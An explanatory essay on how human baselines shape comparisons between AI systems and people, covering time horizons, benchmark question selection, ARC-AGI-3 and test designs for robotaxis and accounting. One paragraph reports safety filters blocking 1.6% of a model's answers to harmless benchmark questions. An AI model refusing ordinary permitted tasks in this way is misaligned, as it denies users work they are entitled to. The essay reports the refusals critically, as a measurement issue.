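METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, states its best-known results in units of human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it first estimates how long each software task takes a human expert. It then fits a logistic curve, like the one in the cut-in study but with the length of the task in place of the time-to-collision:

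chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (human time ÷ time horizon)<sup>s</sup>)

Here *s* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The *time horizon* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Any error in the human times directly affects the horizon. If every task really takes people a fifth as long as assumed, the horizon is a fifth as long too.

The human times come mostly from people METR hired, who were skilled but had never seen the code before. To find out how much that matters, Kwa and colleagues at METR timed both contractors and maintainers on some issues from METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. On one issue, writing simple comments in ten files, the maintainer took five minutes and a contractor took 93. On another, the maintainer took 20 minutes and the contractor took 113, and the contractor's work still needed substantial rework.

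In February 2026, under the current version of the method, Time Horizon 1.1, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours. (Stronger models have appeared since.) METR also publishes the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Converted to maintainers' time, the two figures would be:

| | Contractors' time | If maintainers are 5 times faster | If maintainers are 18 times faster |
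|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 14.5 hours | 2.9 hours | 48 minutes |
| 80% success | 63 minutes | 13 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

This conversion is only a guide to how much the baseline matters, because the range comes from a handful of issues in one organization's code. Many of METR's tasks are also self-contained puzzles that nobody maintains, so the maintainer's advantage wouldn't apply to them. The longest horizons are uncertain too. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, so few human times were long enough to support an estimate of 14.5 hours.

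METR has good reason to use contractors, since an AI model usually starts without knowing the code either. For a company that already employs the maintainer, the shorter horizons based on maintainers' times are more accurate.

The choice of human baseline affects the growth rate of AI time horizons less than their level. Dividing every human time by the same number lowers every model's horizon by the same factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged. If horizons double every seven months, as METR originally found, models would reach any given horizon about 16 months later with a factor of 5 and about 29 months later with a factor of 18. Faster growth would shorten the delay. But if the maintainers' advantage is larger on long tasks than on short ones, growth would also be slower when measured in their time.

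Maintainers are stricter as well as faster. METR later asked maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench, a popular benchmark of software fixes. According to a review titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes, for reasons such as ignoring the project's conventions or breaking other code. A baseline that only requires passing the tests leaves out part of what maintainers do.

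Time limits can reverse a result in software too. Margondai and colleagues cite RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. When both had two hours, the best AI agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as human experts. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents, because the experts kept improving their work while the agents stalled. The experts' advantage may not have lasted, since Opus 5.5 outperformed the best expert attempts in TasteVal's 40-hour experiments.

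## Tasks that favour people or machines

Time limits and missing tools can handicap either side in any test, but some tasks inherently favour people or AI models. People can easily look at a photograph and count the mugs that have no steam rising from them, while AI models are better at following a long chain of logic. The choice of tasks can therefore strongly affect which side scores higher.

### Performance and competence

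*Performance* is what a person or machine does on a given test, while *competence* is the ability the test is meant to reveal. The linguist Noam Chomsky made the distinction famous in the 1960s. Someone who knows English grammar well can still get lost in a very long sentence because their memory is limited.

Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, applied the distinction to AI in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). Firestone argued that when a machine fails where a person succeeds, or the reverse, researchers should check whether the failure has anything to do with the ability being tested. They can do this by putting human limits on the machine, putting the machine's limits on people, or giving each a version of the task that suits it.

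Differences in the task can make an image classifier seem less like a person than it is. Some patterns that look like static or coloured stripes to a person will make a classifier report a starfish, for example, but the classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person is free to say "stripes". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose between the machine's label and a random one, they picked the machine's about 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Elsayed and colleagues at Google blurred a classifier's input roughly as the eye does, and gave people less than a tenth of a second to look at each picture. Under these conditions, altering a picture to fool the classifier also made people more likely to get it wrong, though it affected them much less.

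The philosopher Cameron Buckner warns that critics often compare a machine's actual record with what an ideal person would do, a habit he calls *anthropofabulation*. One common complaint is that neural networks need far more examples than people. Buckner replies that a child who plays with one toy for a minute sees it from many angles and in changing light, which would count as many pictures in a machine's training data. Another complaint is that networks can't explain their decisions, but people often give confident explanations of their own behavior that turn out to be false.

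The first reply works better for vision than for language. Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while language models train on at least a thousand times more, according to research reviewed by Margondai and colleagues.

### A change of verdict on nested grammar

Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, found that unequal instructions had decided the result of earlier studies, which concluded that language models handle nested clauses less reliably than people. In a nested sentence such as "The dogs that the boy near the cars likes are barking", "likes" has to agree with "boy" and "are" with "dogs", although other nouns come in between.

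Lampinen noticed that people tested on nested sentences had received instructions and practice, while the models had received only the sentences. In a 2022 paper, Lampinen added a few examples before each test sentence, which still gave the models much less help than the people had. A large model then made fewer errors than the people and handled deeper nesting than they had seen. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance when they first saw the hardest sentences.

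Later research has found similar effects elsewhere. Hu and Frank (2024) found that language models scored lower when a more demanding test was used to measure the same ability, and the drop was largest for small models with little training. In 2025, researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on puzzles above a certain size. Critics pointed out that models had been marked wrong for failing to solve some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution.

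It can take several experiments to find out why a model fails a task. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes an example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people at analogies such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Lewis and Mitchell repeated the test with a scrambled alphabet. People did about as well as before, but GPT models did much worse, which suggested that they had relied on familiar material. Webb, Holyoak and Lu then let a newer model write and run code. It could now solve the scrambled problems, so the earlier failures may have come from difficulty counting along an unfamiliar alphabet rather than difficulty with analogy.

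A benchmark that marks only the answers can also overstate what a model has understood. Mitchell and colleagues gave people and three reasoning models simple grid puzzles and asked for the rule behind each answer. When they got a puzzle right, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, and the models about 70%. For the rest of their correct answers, the models had used a rule that was wrong, or that fitted the examples without capturing the idea being tested.

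### When the excuse doesn't matter

A company that wants its invoices processed cares little why an AI system got them wrong, nor does a passenger in an automated car care much why it failed to detect a cyclist. On this view, competence that doesn't show up in results is worth nothing, and distinguishing it from performance is a way of making excuses for machines.

The objection holds when the test has the same constraints as the job, but not when a constraint exists only in the test or is very easy to remove. A system that will have to work from blurry scans should be judged by its score on blurry scans, not clean ones. But anyone who rejected a language model in 2022 because it failed Lampinen's sentences without examples would have rejected a system that worked when given a few lines of examples.

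It also fails when someone uses the score to predict performance on a different task. A company that tests a system on invoices and then uses it on contracts needs to know why the system made its mistakes. Difficulty reading images would matter less if the contracts arrived as text, but difficulty with arithmetic might matter just as much.

### Eyes and lidar

In driving, people and machines differ in what they can sense. Lidar measures distance directly, while drivers have to estimate it. Schoettle (2017), in *Sensor Fusion*, a University of Michigan report, compared the human eye with the sensors of automated cars. The report is now a historical document, since sensors and the software behind them have changed a great deal, but its figures show how the choice of test decides the winner:

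| | Human eye | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | At least 1,000 m by day; about 75 m at night with low beams | About 200 m, day or night | About 250 m, day or night |
| Finest detail | 0.02° | 0.1° | 0.5° to 5° |
| The same at 200 m | 7 cm | 35 cm | 1.7 to 17 m |
| Distance | Estimated | Measured | Measured |

The third row follows from the second by trigonometry. At noon, a pedestrian half a meter wide and 200 m away is about seven times as wide as the smallest detail a driver can make out, but hardly wider than the smallest detail the lidar can detect, so the driver would do better on a test of recognizing people at that distance. At midnight, the lidar's view is unchanged, but the driver can't see the pedestrian. The lidar is better at measuring distance at any hour.

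Schoettle concluded that machines were better at reacting quickly, staying consistent and handling many inputs at once, and that people were still ahead in perception and reasoning. One piece of evidence was that CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out programs, still worked. That evidence is now out of date, because in 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich built a program that could solve all the picture puzzles in a widely used version.

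A driver scores low at measuring distance mostly because of the limits of human eyes. That score is weak evidence of how the driver would handle a crowded street, just as a lidar's high score is weak evidence of how good the software that uses its data is. To compare judgment alone, researchers could show drivers the lidar's distances on a display, then record what speed the drivers and the software each choose.

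Nobody should correct for the lidar, though, when deciding which cars to allow on the road. If a car avoids more crashes because lidar lets it measure distance in the dark, that is a good reason to fit lidar.

### Keeping the questions a model gets wrong

Benchmark designers can also favor one side through the way they select questions. Suppose an AI model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. A researcher who wants a harder test keeps only the 100 it missed. If people's mistakes have nothing to do with the model's, the scores are:

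| | All 1,000 questions | The 100 the model missed |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | 90% | 0% |
| People who get 95% right | 95% | About 95% |
| People who get 80% right | 80% | About 80% |

The selection increases the human lead from 5 points to 95. In the last row, the model goes from 10 points ahead of those people on the full set to 80 points behind on the retained set. In practice, questions that are hard for a model are often harder for people too, so human scores would also fall, but rarely to zero.

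The model's score of zero may not last either. If all its mistakes were random slips, the same model would get about 90 of the 100 retained questions right on a second attempt. A different model, with different weaknesses, might also do well immediately. Some of the rapid progress after such a benchmark launches can therefore come from selecting questions that the first model got wrong.

Designers have good reason to select tasks that are hard for AI, since a test that every model passes can't rank the models. *OccuBench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated professional tasks, has versions of each task at several levels of difficulty. Its designers removed tasks that were always or never solved. For each remaining task, they kept only the version with the lowest success rate. The resulting scores are useful for ranking AI agents but underestimate how often an agent would succeed at ordinary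 work.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google built *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, partly in this way. A question could enter only if at least one of five AI models got it wrong at least once in four tries. That is a much looser filter than keeping only failures. If all five models had a 98% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, at least one of the 20 answers would still be wrong about a third of the time:

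1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.33

The designers also dropped questions that too many people had missed. Both filters favor people, but the best models still outscored them, at least on a single try.

The benchmark is mainly meant to measure consistency. Each of its 136 original questions has three close variants, such as the same counting problem with different objects. To pass a family of four questions, a model has to answer each one correctly in all four attempts, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

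| | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |
| People | 90.8% | Not measured |

Twelve of the 18 models had a higher single-try score than the people, although the twelfth was ahead by only 0.4 points. The people answered only the original questions, but the leading models did about as well on the variants as on the originals, so this probably makes little difference to the comparison.

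The second column has no human figure because each person answered each question once. If people had a 90.8% chance of getting each answer right and their mistakes were random, they would get 16 out of 16 about 21% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because mistakes tend to fall on the same questions. By the same calculation, GPT-6.2 Astra would pass 70% of the families, but it actually passes 92.4%. The benchmark gives no evidence that people are more consistent than the best models at these tasks, and finding out would require testing people repeatedly.

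Kelly and colleagues argue that models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because nearly every model got at least one answer right in every family. This is weak evidence, because a model that guessed correctly a quarter of the time would get at least one of 16 answers right 99% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's results suggest that it did lack the ability to answer some questions. It got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so nearly all its errors came from the roughly 2% of questions that it got wrong every time.

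The effect of reasoning time is better evidence about competence. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of mathematical and symbolic families it passed fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. The model clearly had the ability but needed more reasoning to show it. On visual tasks its score fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%, presumably because extra reasoning hardly helped when the model had misread the picture. Across all 18 models, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

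On the full set of 315 candidate questions, people were most accurate on visual ones (84%) and least accurate on mathematical and symbolic ones (76%). Three of the four people who had to list the capital letters in a sentence missed one or added one. The types of question that were easier for people tended to be harder for models, so a designer could move the result in either direction by changing the proportion of counting puzzles to logic puzzles, even if every question were fair.

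Safety filters blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's answers on the benchmark, even though the questions were harmless. Kelly and colleagues count these as failures, since a model should not refuse basic tasks. The model passes 63.0% of families on this basis, and would pass 67.4% if the blocked answers were counted as correct. The 63.0% figure is more useful to a customer, but a psychologist who wants to know whether the model can count would do better to leave the blocked answers out.

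### ARC-AGI-3 from under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize selected the games in ARC-AGI-3, which are video games without instructions, more for being manageable for people than for being hard for AI. It revised or removed games that people found too difficult. *ARC-AGI-3* also describes a check in which a program pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps, to make sure that luck alone could not get a player past the later levels. Neither step selected games because leading models had failed them.

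Even so, the models scored below 1% in March 2026. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard test setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. He also reported 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup, so which model is ahead depends on the setup.

The scoring squares the ratio of human to AI actions, so a model that finished every level with 19% more actions than the baseline player would score about 70%. Failing some levels would also lower the score, so 70.3% could result from either. ARC Prize describes a score of 100% as matching or beating the baseline on every level.

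Most people would not score 100%. ARC Prize tested 458 people and published 342 attempts at the 25 public games. Players completed the game in 145 of those attempts (42%), based on adding up the figures in its table. In one game with six levels, four of the ten players finished, two never got past the first level, and the group completed 32 of 60 levels. Even if they had all played those 32 levels as efficiently as the baseline player, their average score would be about 53%, assuming that every level counts equally. An AI system that scores 70.3% therefore probably outperforms the typical member of the public, if the private games are about as hard as the public ones.

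The 30-point difference between the two setups raises Firestone's question again. ARC Prize states that people and AI received identical information, but they received it in different forms. People saw a colored picture, while models typically get each frame as a 64-by-64 grid of numbers. Few people could play a game by reading 4,096 numbers a turn. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, governs results on the benchmark. If so, the early scores understated how well models could plan, even though the designers meant to test reasoning and keep perception easy.

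An adapted setup can also go too far by doing part of the model's work. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, entries from May 2026 scored between 5.2% and 63.1% on the public games, depending partly on the setup. An April entry with "maximum human intelligence" built in scored 95.3%. Someone who only wants the games solved can credit the whole system, but judging how well a model learns an unfamiliar game requires finding out how much the setup's designers had worked out beforehand.

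### Perfect scores that nobody measured

Some human baselines are assumed rather than measured. In a chart of human and AI results, Margondai and colleagues set the human score at 100% for two benchmarks because the tasks were meant to be routine for people. One is a simulated software company in which the best AI agents completed about 30% of the tasks. The other covers household chores, where robots succeeded 12% of the time. The chart labels both human scores "task doable", meaning that a person could do the tasks.

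People seldom get everything right on supposedly easy tests. They scored 92% on GAIA, a set of questions that its designers called conceptually simple for humans, and 62% of 13,405 human attempts at the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles succeeded. When household robots score 12% on chores, it hardly matters whether people would score 100% or 85%. Assuming that people would score 100% becomes a problem when AI gets close. A robot that did 93% of the chores would then look worse than people, even though it might be better than most of them.

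The same assumption lies behind *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a much-reported study from the University of California, Berkeley. The College Fix's *'Far from human level'* (2026) announced in July that AI models had scored below 25% on the study's job tasks, but the study includes no human score.

The exam's tasks are projects that professionals had already completed, often over days or weeks, in 55 fields from mold design to orchestral transcription. The best AI agent fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that one of the exam's creators said they made it to check predictions that AI would surpass humans in almost all jobs by 2027.

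The implied human baseline is 100%, because a professional produced each project and the scoring checks the agent's work against an expert's reference. But those professionals chose projects they had already finished in their own field, and they had days or weeks to do them, while the agents had five hours. The limit probably had little effect on the agents, since only 3.8% of runs reached it, but a person might not finish in five hours. The marking is also strict, and nobody knows how often a second expert would pass. In the mold-design task, each number had to be within 1% of the reference, and in the transcription task a missing file meant a score of zero.

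No individual could score anywhere near 100% on the whole exam. Someone who could do every task in five of the 55 fields would score about 9%, if the tasks were spread evenly across fields. The best agent's 24% is well above human level by that standard, but probably well below the level of specialists working in their own fields.

The choice of tasks also lowered the headline figure. The public set includes all of the hardest tier, made up of tasks that most agents fail completely, while the private set has a larger share of easier tasks. When Sun and colleagues ran one agent on the full collection, it passed more often than on the public set.

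The study does show that the agents of mid-2026 could not complete most of these projects to a professional's specification. That may be enough for a firm deciding whether to hand over such work, but calling the agents "far from human level" requires a human baseline. At a week each, repeating all of the roughly 150 public tasks could take an expert about three years, which may explain why nobody has done it. A smaller study would be feasible, since three specialists attempting each of 20 tasks under the agents' five-hour limit would need at most 300 hours in total.

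## Matching the baseline to the question

The right human baseline depends on what someone will do with the result. Five common questions call for different comparisons:

| Question | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Should the system replace the people who do a job now? | Those people, with their usual tools and colleagues |
| Should it get a license to operate? | A competent person, even if many people fall short of that standard |
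| Does it exceed human ability? | The best experts available |
| Should people use it in their work? | The same people without it, and the system alone |
| Does it think as people do? | People working under matched constraints |

A firm deciding whether to replace its invoice clerks with an AI system needs to compare the system's mistakes with those the clerks make in their normal work. If the clerks already use AI to read scanned invoices, testing them without it would exaggerate the gain. But current staff performance is an easy baseline to beat when a workplace is badly run. A clinic whose overworked staff miss a third of fractures would approve a system that misses a quarter, even though hiring one more person might do more good. The clinic should also compare the system with other ways to spend the same money.

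A license protects people who never chose to take the risk, such as pedestrians, so the average performer is too low a standard. New UN regulations require automated vehicles to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News (2026). But this standard can also cause harm. Suppose current drivers on certain roads injure 100 people a year, competent drivers would injure 60, and automated cars would injure 75. Refusing to license the cars would then result in 25 more injuries a year. A regulator could reasonably license them anyway, but should then say that they are safer than current drivers and less safe than competent ones.

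The claim that an AI "exceeds human ability" covers everyone, so one person who does better refutes it. It therefore needs a baseline of the best experts, with enough time and good tools. But nobody can test every expert, and the best score rises with the number tested, so a critic can always ask for one more. Researchers can limit this problem by naming the experts and the number of attempts in advance, and by claiming only that the AI beat those experts. Testing the AI on long-standing open problems avoids the issue almost entirely, because every expert who has tried to solve them has failed.

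### When people will keep using the tool

If people will keep doing the job with AI, the main comparison is between their work with and without it. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 such comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations on average, which would put the typical aided person at about the 70th percentile of unaided people.

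Only 171 of the comparisons also included AI working alone. In those, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Some of that gap may be due to chance, because the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have been inflated by luck. Even so, the result is a serious objection to relying on a comparison of people with and without AI. An AI tool can help everyone who uses it and still do better on its own, so the test needs a third group in which the AI works alone.

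Human-AI teams can outperform both people alone and AI alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence test items on which people alone and AI alone were about equally accurate. All three ways of combining them beat both, with odds of a correct answer about 2.7 times as high. If each alone got half the items right, that would raise accuracy to about 73%. Teams can also do well in real work. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reviews a randomized trial of mammography screening in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.1 to 6.1 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44.3%.

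Tests of dangerous abilities also need to compare people with and without the model, because the danger usually comes from a person using it. Researchers often call the difference "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence may not show.

### When the question is about thinking

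To support a claim about cognition, a comparison needs to give people and machines the same information, instructions and practice. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) reject human tests for this purpose in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* and call for tests developed specifically for AI. Matching the conditions doesn't fully answer their objection. A vocabulary test may be a fair guide to a person's general reasoning because vocabulary and reasoning tend to be correlated in people, but they may not be correlated in machines.

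Melanie Mitchell recommends control experiments, which have a long history in animal research. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts the case of Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. A commission concluded in 1904 that the ability was genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse was reading facial expressions to know when to stop tapping. Without Pfungst's controls, a comparison between Hans and a person would have been misleading even if both had taken the same arithmetic test under identical conditions.

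### Designing the comparison

Medical regulators have had to work out this kind of test in detail. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) is US guidance on testing software that points out possible abnormalities in medical scans. Its advice carries over to most comparisons between people and AI, in roughly this order:

1. **State the decision.** Write down who will decide what, and which results would lead to which choice.
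2. **Fix the population, the summary statistic and the measure before seeing any results.** The FDA also asks for success criteria in advance. Without them, the developer of the system that scored 72 in the ten-person example could test everyone, then report the median of 62.5 and leave out the top score of 95.
3. **Match the items and conditions, or justify the differences.** The FDA's usual control is ordinary clinical practice without the software. A difference is easier to defend if it will also exist on the job.
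4. **Recruit, train and pay the participants.** They should resemble the people the baseline stands for, and have practiced with the equipment and the answer format. Pay should give them a reason to be accurate. If the same people see the same cases twice, the FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that they don't remember their answers.
5. **Sample enough people and enough tasks.** The FDA wants a separate justification for each number. A small pilot study can show how much people and tasks vary.
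6. **Report the whole distribution, with its uncertainty.** Readers can then work out the median, the top tenth or any other figure they need.

When a human baseline isn't feasible, developers following the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues should explain why and give readers another way to interpret the score, such as earlier models' results or expert judgment.

### People and tasks vary separately

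A study can test a great many people and still say little about a job if it uses only a few tasks. Suppose people's average scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the AI system's lead over people varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. Ignoring the random noise in single answers, the uncertainty in the system's average lead is

standard error = √(10² ÷ number of people + 20² ÷ number of tasks)

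If the measured lead is 12 points, three possible studies would give these results:

| Study | Part from people | Part from tasks | Standard error | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 5 tasks | 1 | 80 | 9.0 | −6 to 30 |
| 1,000 people, 5 tasks | 0.1 | 80 | 8.9 | −6 to 30 |
| 20 people, 25 tasks | 5 | 16 | 4.6 | 3 to 21 |

Testing ten times as many people makes almost no difference. The last study collects the same 500 answers as the first but spreads them over more tasks, and only the last shows that the system is probably ahead. A researcher who ignored the variation between tasks in the first study would report a standard error of 1 and an interval of 10 to 14, which is far too confident. (With only five tasks, a stricter calculation would make the first two intervals wider still.)

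Psychologists have the same problem when they show many people a few words or faces. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show that with a fixed number of items, adding people often raises the chance of detecting a real difference only up to a limit, which can be well below 100%. They cite a field in which the average study had 80 participants and 12 items. They suggest giving different people different items if each person can manage only a few.

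Medical studies of AI have related flaws. According to a commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, the study treated more than 16,000 findings as independent, even though it had only 11 radiologists and 50 cases. This probably overstated the statistical significance of its results.

Whether variation between tasks counts as uncertainty depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report* separates accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a clerk's job consists of exactly five tasks and the test includes all five, there are no other tasks to generalize to. Likewise, a firm that tests all 12 of its accountants doesn't need to allow for untested accountants, unless it wants to make a claim about the profession.

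### A robotaxi near schools

Suppose a city must decide whether driverless cars may drive past its schools at drop-off and pick-up times. This is a licensing question, so the baseline is a careful and competent driver. The numbers in this design and the next are assumptions chosen to show how the test would work.

Crash records can't settle the question in time. Suppose careful drivers seriously injure a child once in 10 million passes. If a fleet makes N passes without such an injury, the highest rate still plausible at the 95% level is about 3 ÷ N, so the fleet would need about 30 million injury-free passes to show that it does better. With 3,000 cars each passing a school four times a day, 180 days a year, that would take about 14 years.

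The city therefore hires an outside laboratory to run the test in a simulator. The laboratory recruits 60 experienced drivers with clean records, including bus drivers and driving instructors, and has an examiner ride with each one to confirm that they drive carefully. It builds 240 scenes from recordings of real school streets. Each person drives 40 of them, so ten people drive each scene, and the company's software drives all 240. The company doesn't see the scenes beforehand.

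During these drives, the laboratory records how each driver approaches every gap from which a child could emerge, then calculates what would have happened if a child had run out when the car was 5, 10 or 15 m away. Nobody actually runs out, because drivers who expected it would slow down. At the end of the session, each driver faces one real surprise, and the laboratory uses the response times to set how quickly the human drivers brake in the calculation. It gets the software's responses by running it through the same events.

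The measure is the expected number of serious injuries per 1,000 run-outs, based on the speed at impact. The result depends on the approach speed that the robotaxi and the human drivers each choose, so the test also needs a limit on delay. Otherwise, a car that never moved would get a perfect score. The city could require the robotaxi to take at most 15 seconds longer than the careful drivers to pass a school.

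Suppose the careful drivers average 40 serious injuries per 1,000 run-outs and the robotaxi averages 26, or 0.65 times as many. The company can say its car is better than careful human drivers in simulated school traffic if the robotaxi meets the delay limit and the 95% interval for the injury ratio, accounting for variation across both drivers and scenes, runs from 0.48 to 0.88. An interval from 0.40 to 1.05 would not support that claim, because it includes 1, which means no difference in injury rates.

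The design's main weakness is that people may drive more carefully when watched. The laboratory can check for this by measuring the speeds of ordinary traffic outside the same schools. Those speeds would also provide an average-driver baseline.

### An AI that prepares company accounts

Suppose an accounting firm wants to know whether AI should prepare its clients' monthly accounts. The AI would replace the firm's own staff, so the baseline is those staff working as they normally do, with their software, their notes on each client and a senior colleague to review the result.

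The firm can measure this during its normal work. It has 240 clients and 40 accountants, each responsible for six clients. Every month for a year, it picks 20 clients at random, without repeats, and has the AI prepare the same accounts as the accountant. The firm sends out only the accountant's version. Some months are harder than others, so the test runs for a full year. Picking clients at random avoids a test made up of cases that people or AI find unusually difficult.

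Accountants can email a client about a missing receipt, so the AI needs some way to ask too, such as having an employee pass on its questions. Different senior colleagues review the two versions, since anyone who had seen one would find mistakes in the other more easily. Outside auditors then check both without knowing who prepared which. The AI gets one attempt at each set of accounts, because that is all it would get in practice.

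The main measure is the share of accounts that, after review, still contain a material error, meaning one large enough to affect a reader's decisions. Suppose the auditors find such errors in 29 of the accountants' 240 sets (12%) and 12 of the AI's 240 (5%). The difference is 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 12. If a few accountants made most of the mistakes, and this doubled the variance of the accountants' estimated error rate, the interval would widen to about 1 to 14.

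The firm should also require that the total amount misstated is no larger with the AI, because one invented payment could do more damage than a dozen misfiled invoices. If the AI passes both tests, the firm can say that it is better than the firm's own accountants at preparing monthly accounts for clients like these. The tests wouldn't show that it is better than the best accountants, or that it can advise a client in financial trouble.

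If the firm decides to keep its accountants and give them the AI, it would need a further comparison that randomly assigns some clients to accountants who use the AI. Given the results of Vaccaro and colleagues, the firm shouldn't assume that these accountants would do better than the AI alone.

### The case for testing teams

Some researchers think AI evaluation has focused too much on beating people. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call for more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, go further and argue that pitting AI against people is pushing AI development in the wrong direction.

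Their argument is partly economic. Benchmarks influence what developers build, so a field that rewards systems for outscoring unaided people will tend to produce technology that replaces workers. Technology that complements workers is more likely to raise wages and create new tasks.

They also argue that solo tests miss abilities that matter in joint work, such as asking a good question, admitting uncertainty or helping a colleague learn. They cite research by Bansal and colleagues in which making an AI system more accurate on its own could make the team perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the system would be wrong.

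The proposed first benchmark would use real software problems and four conditions: a person alone, AI alone, the two working together in real time, and the two working separately on a shared task. Besides the quality and speed of the work, researchers would measure whether people were right to accept or overrule the AI, and how well they solved new problems without it afterward. The last measure could help identify tools that improve current work while eroding their users' skills.

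Such tests are slow and expensive, and results depend on how good participants are at working with AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using simulated users for early rounds, though they acknowledge current ones probably underrepresent human fatigue and bias. They would reserve tests with real participants mainly for systems close to deployment. They also accept that a self-driving car needs testing on its own.

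The case for measuring teamwork is strong wherever people will keep using the tool. The economic argument is less certain, because an employer who wants to cut staff can run a replacement test regardless of what academic benchmarks measure. Team testing also still needs a human baseline. Two of the four conditions are a person alone and AI alone, and without them nobody could tell whether working together had helped.

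### The case for absolute targets

Another option is to set a fixed limit on harm. Engineers don't certify an elevator by comparing its safety with that of a person lifting passengers by rope. People may accept some harm from human drivers only because they see no way to prevent it. If machines can do much better, matching people is a poor goal. A fixed limit also stays the same when human drivers become more distracted.

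Another reason for fixed limits is that a flaw in an automated driving system can affect the whole fleet on the same day, while a human driver's bad habit affects only one car. A fleet could beat the human average over a year and still have a fault that made it dangerous in fog. A limit on harm in each set of conditions would be more likely to catch such a fault than a comparison of yearly averages.

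Regulators already use both approaches. UN News reports that the UN regulations require a system to match a competent driver and manufacturers to show that it poses no unreasonable risk. According to a record of the negotiations published on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the drafts rely more on safety management, a reasoned safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

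A safety limit is hard to choose without a human baseline. Suppose a regulator allows one fatal crash per 10 million hours of driving, which is one per 200 million miles at an average of 20 mph. At the rate Teoh and colleagues found, human drivers would have about 4.4 fatal crashes over that distance, so the limit is more than four times as strict as the average driver's record. Without the human figure, the regulator couldn't tell whether the limit was demanding or lax, or estimate how many people would die if the limit kept cars twice as safe as human drivers off the road.

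Human results can also expose a faulty test. NIST looked at the results of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found that the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and models, or that the writers may have misjudged what people find hard. Giving the questions to people would help show which explanation is right.
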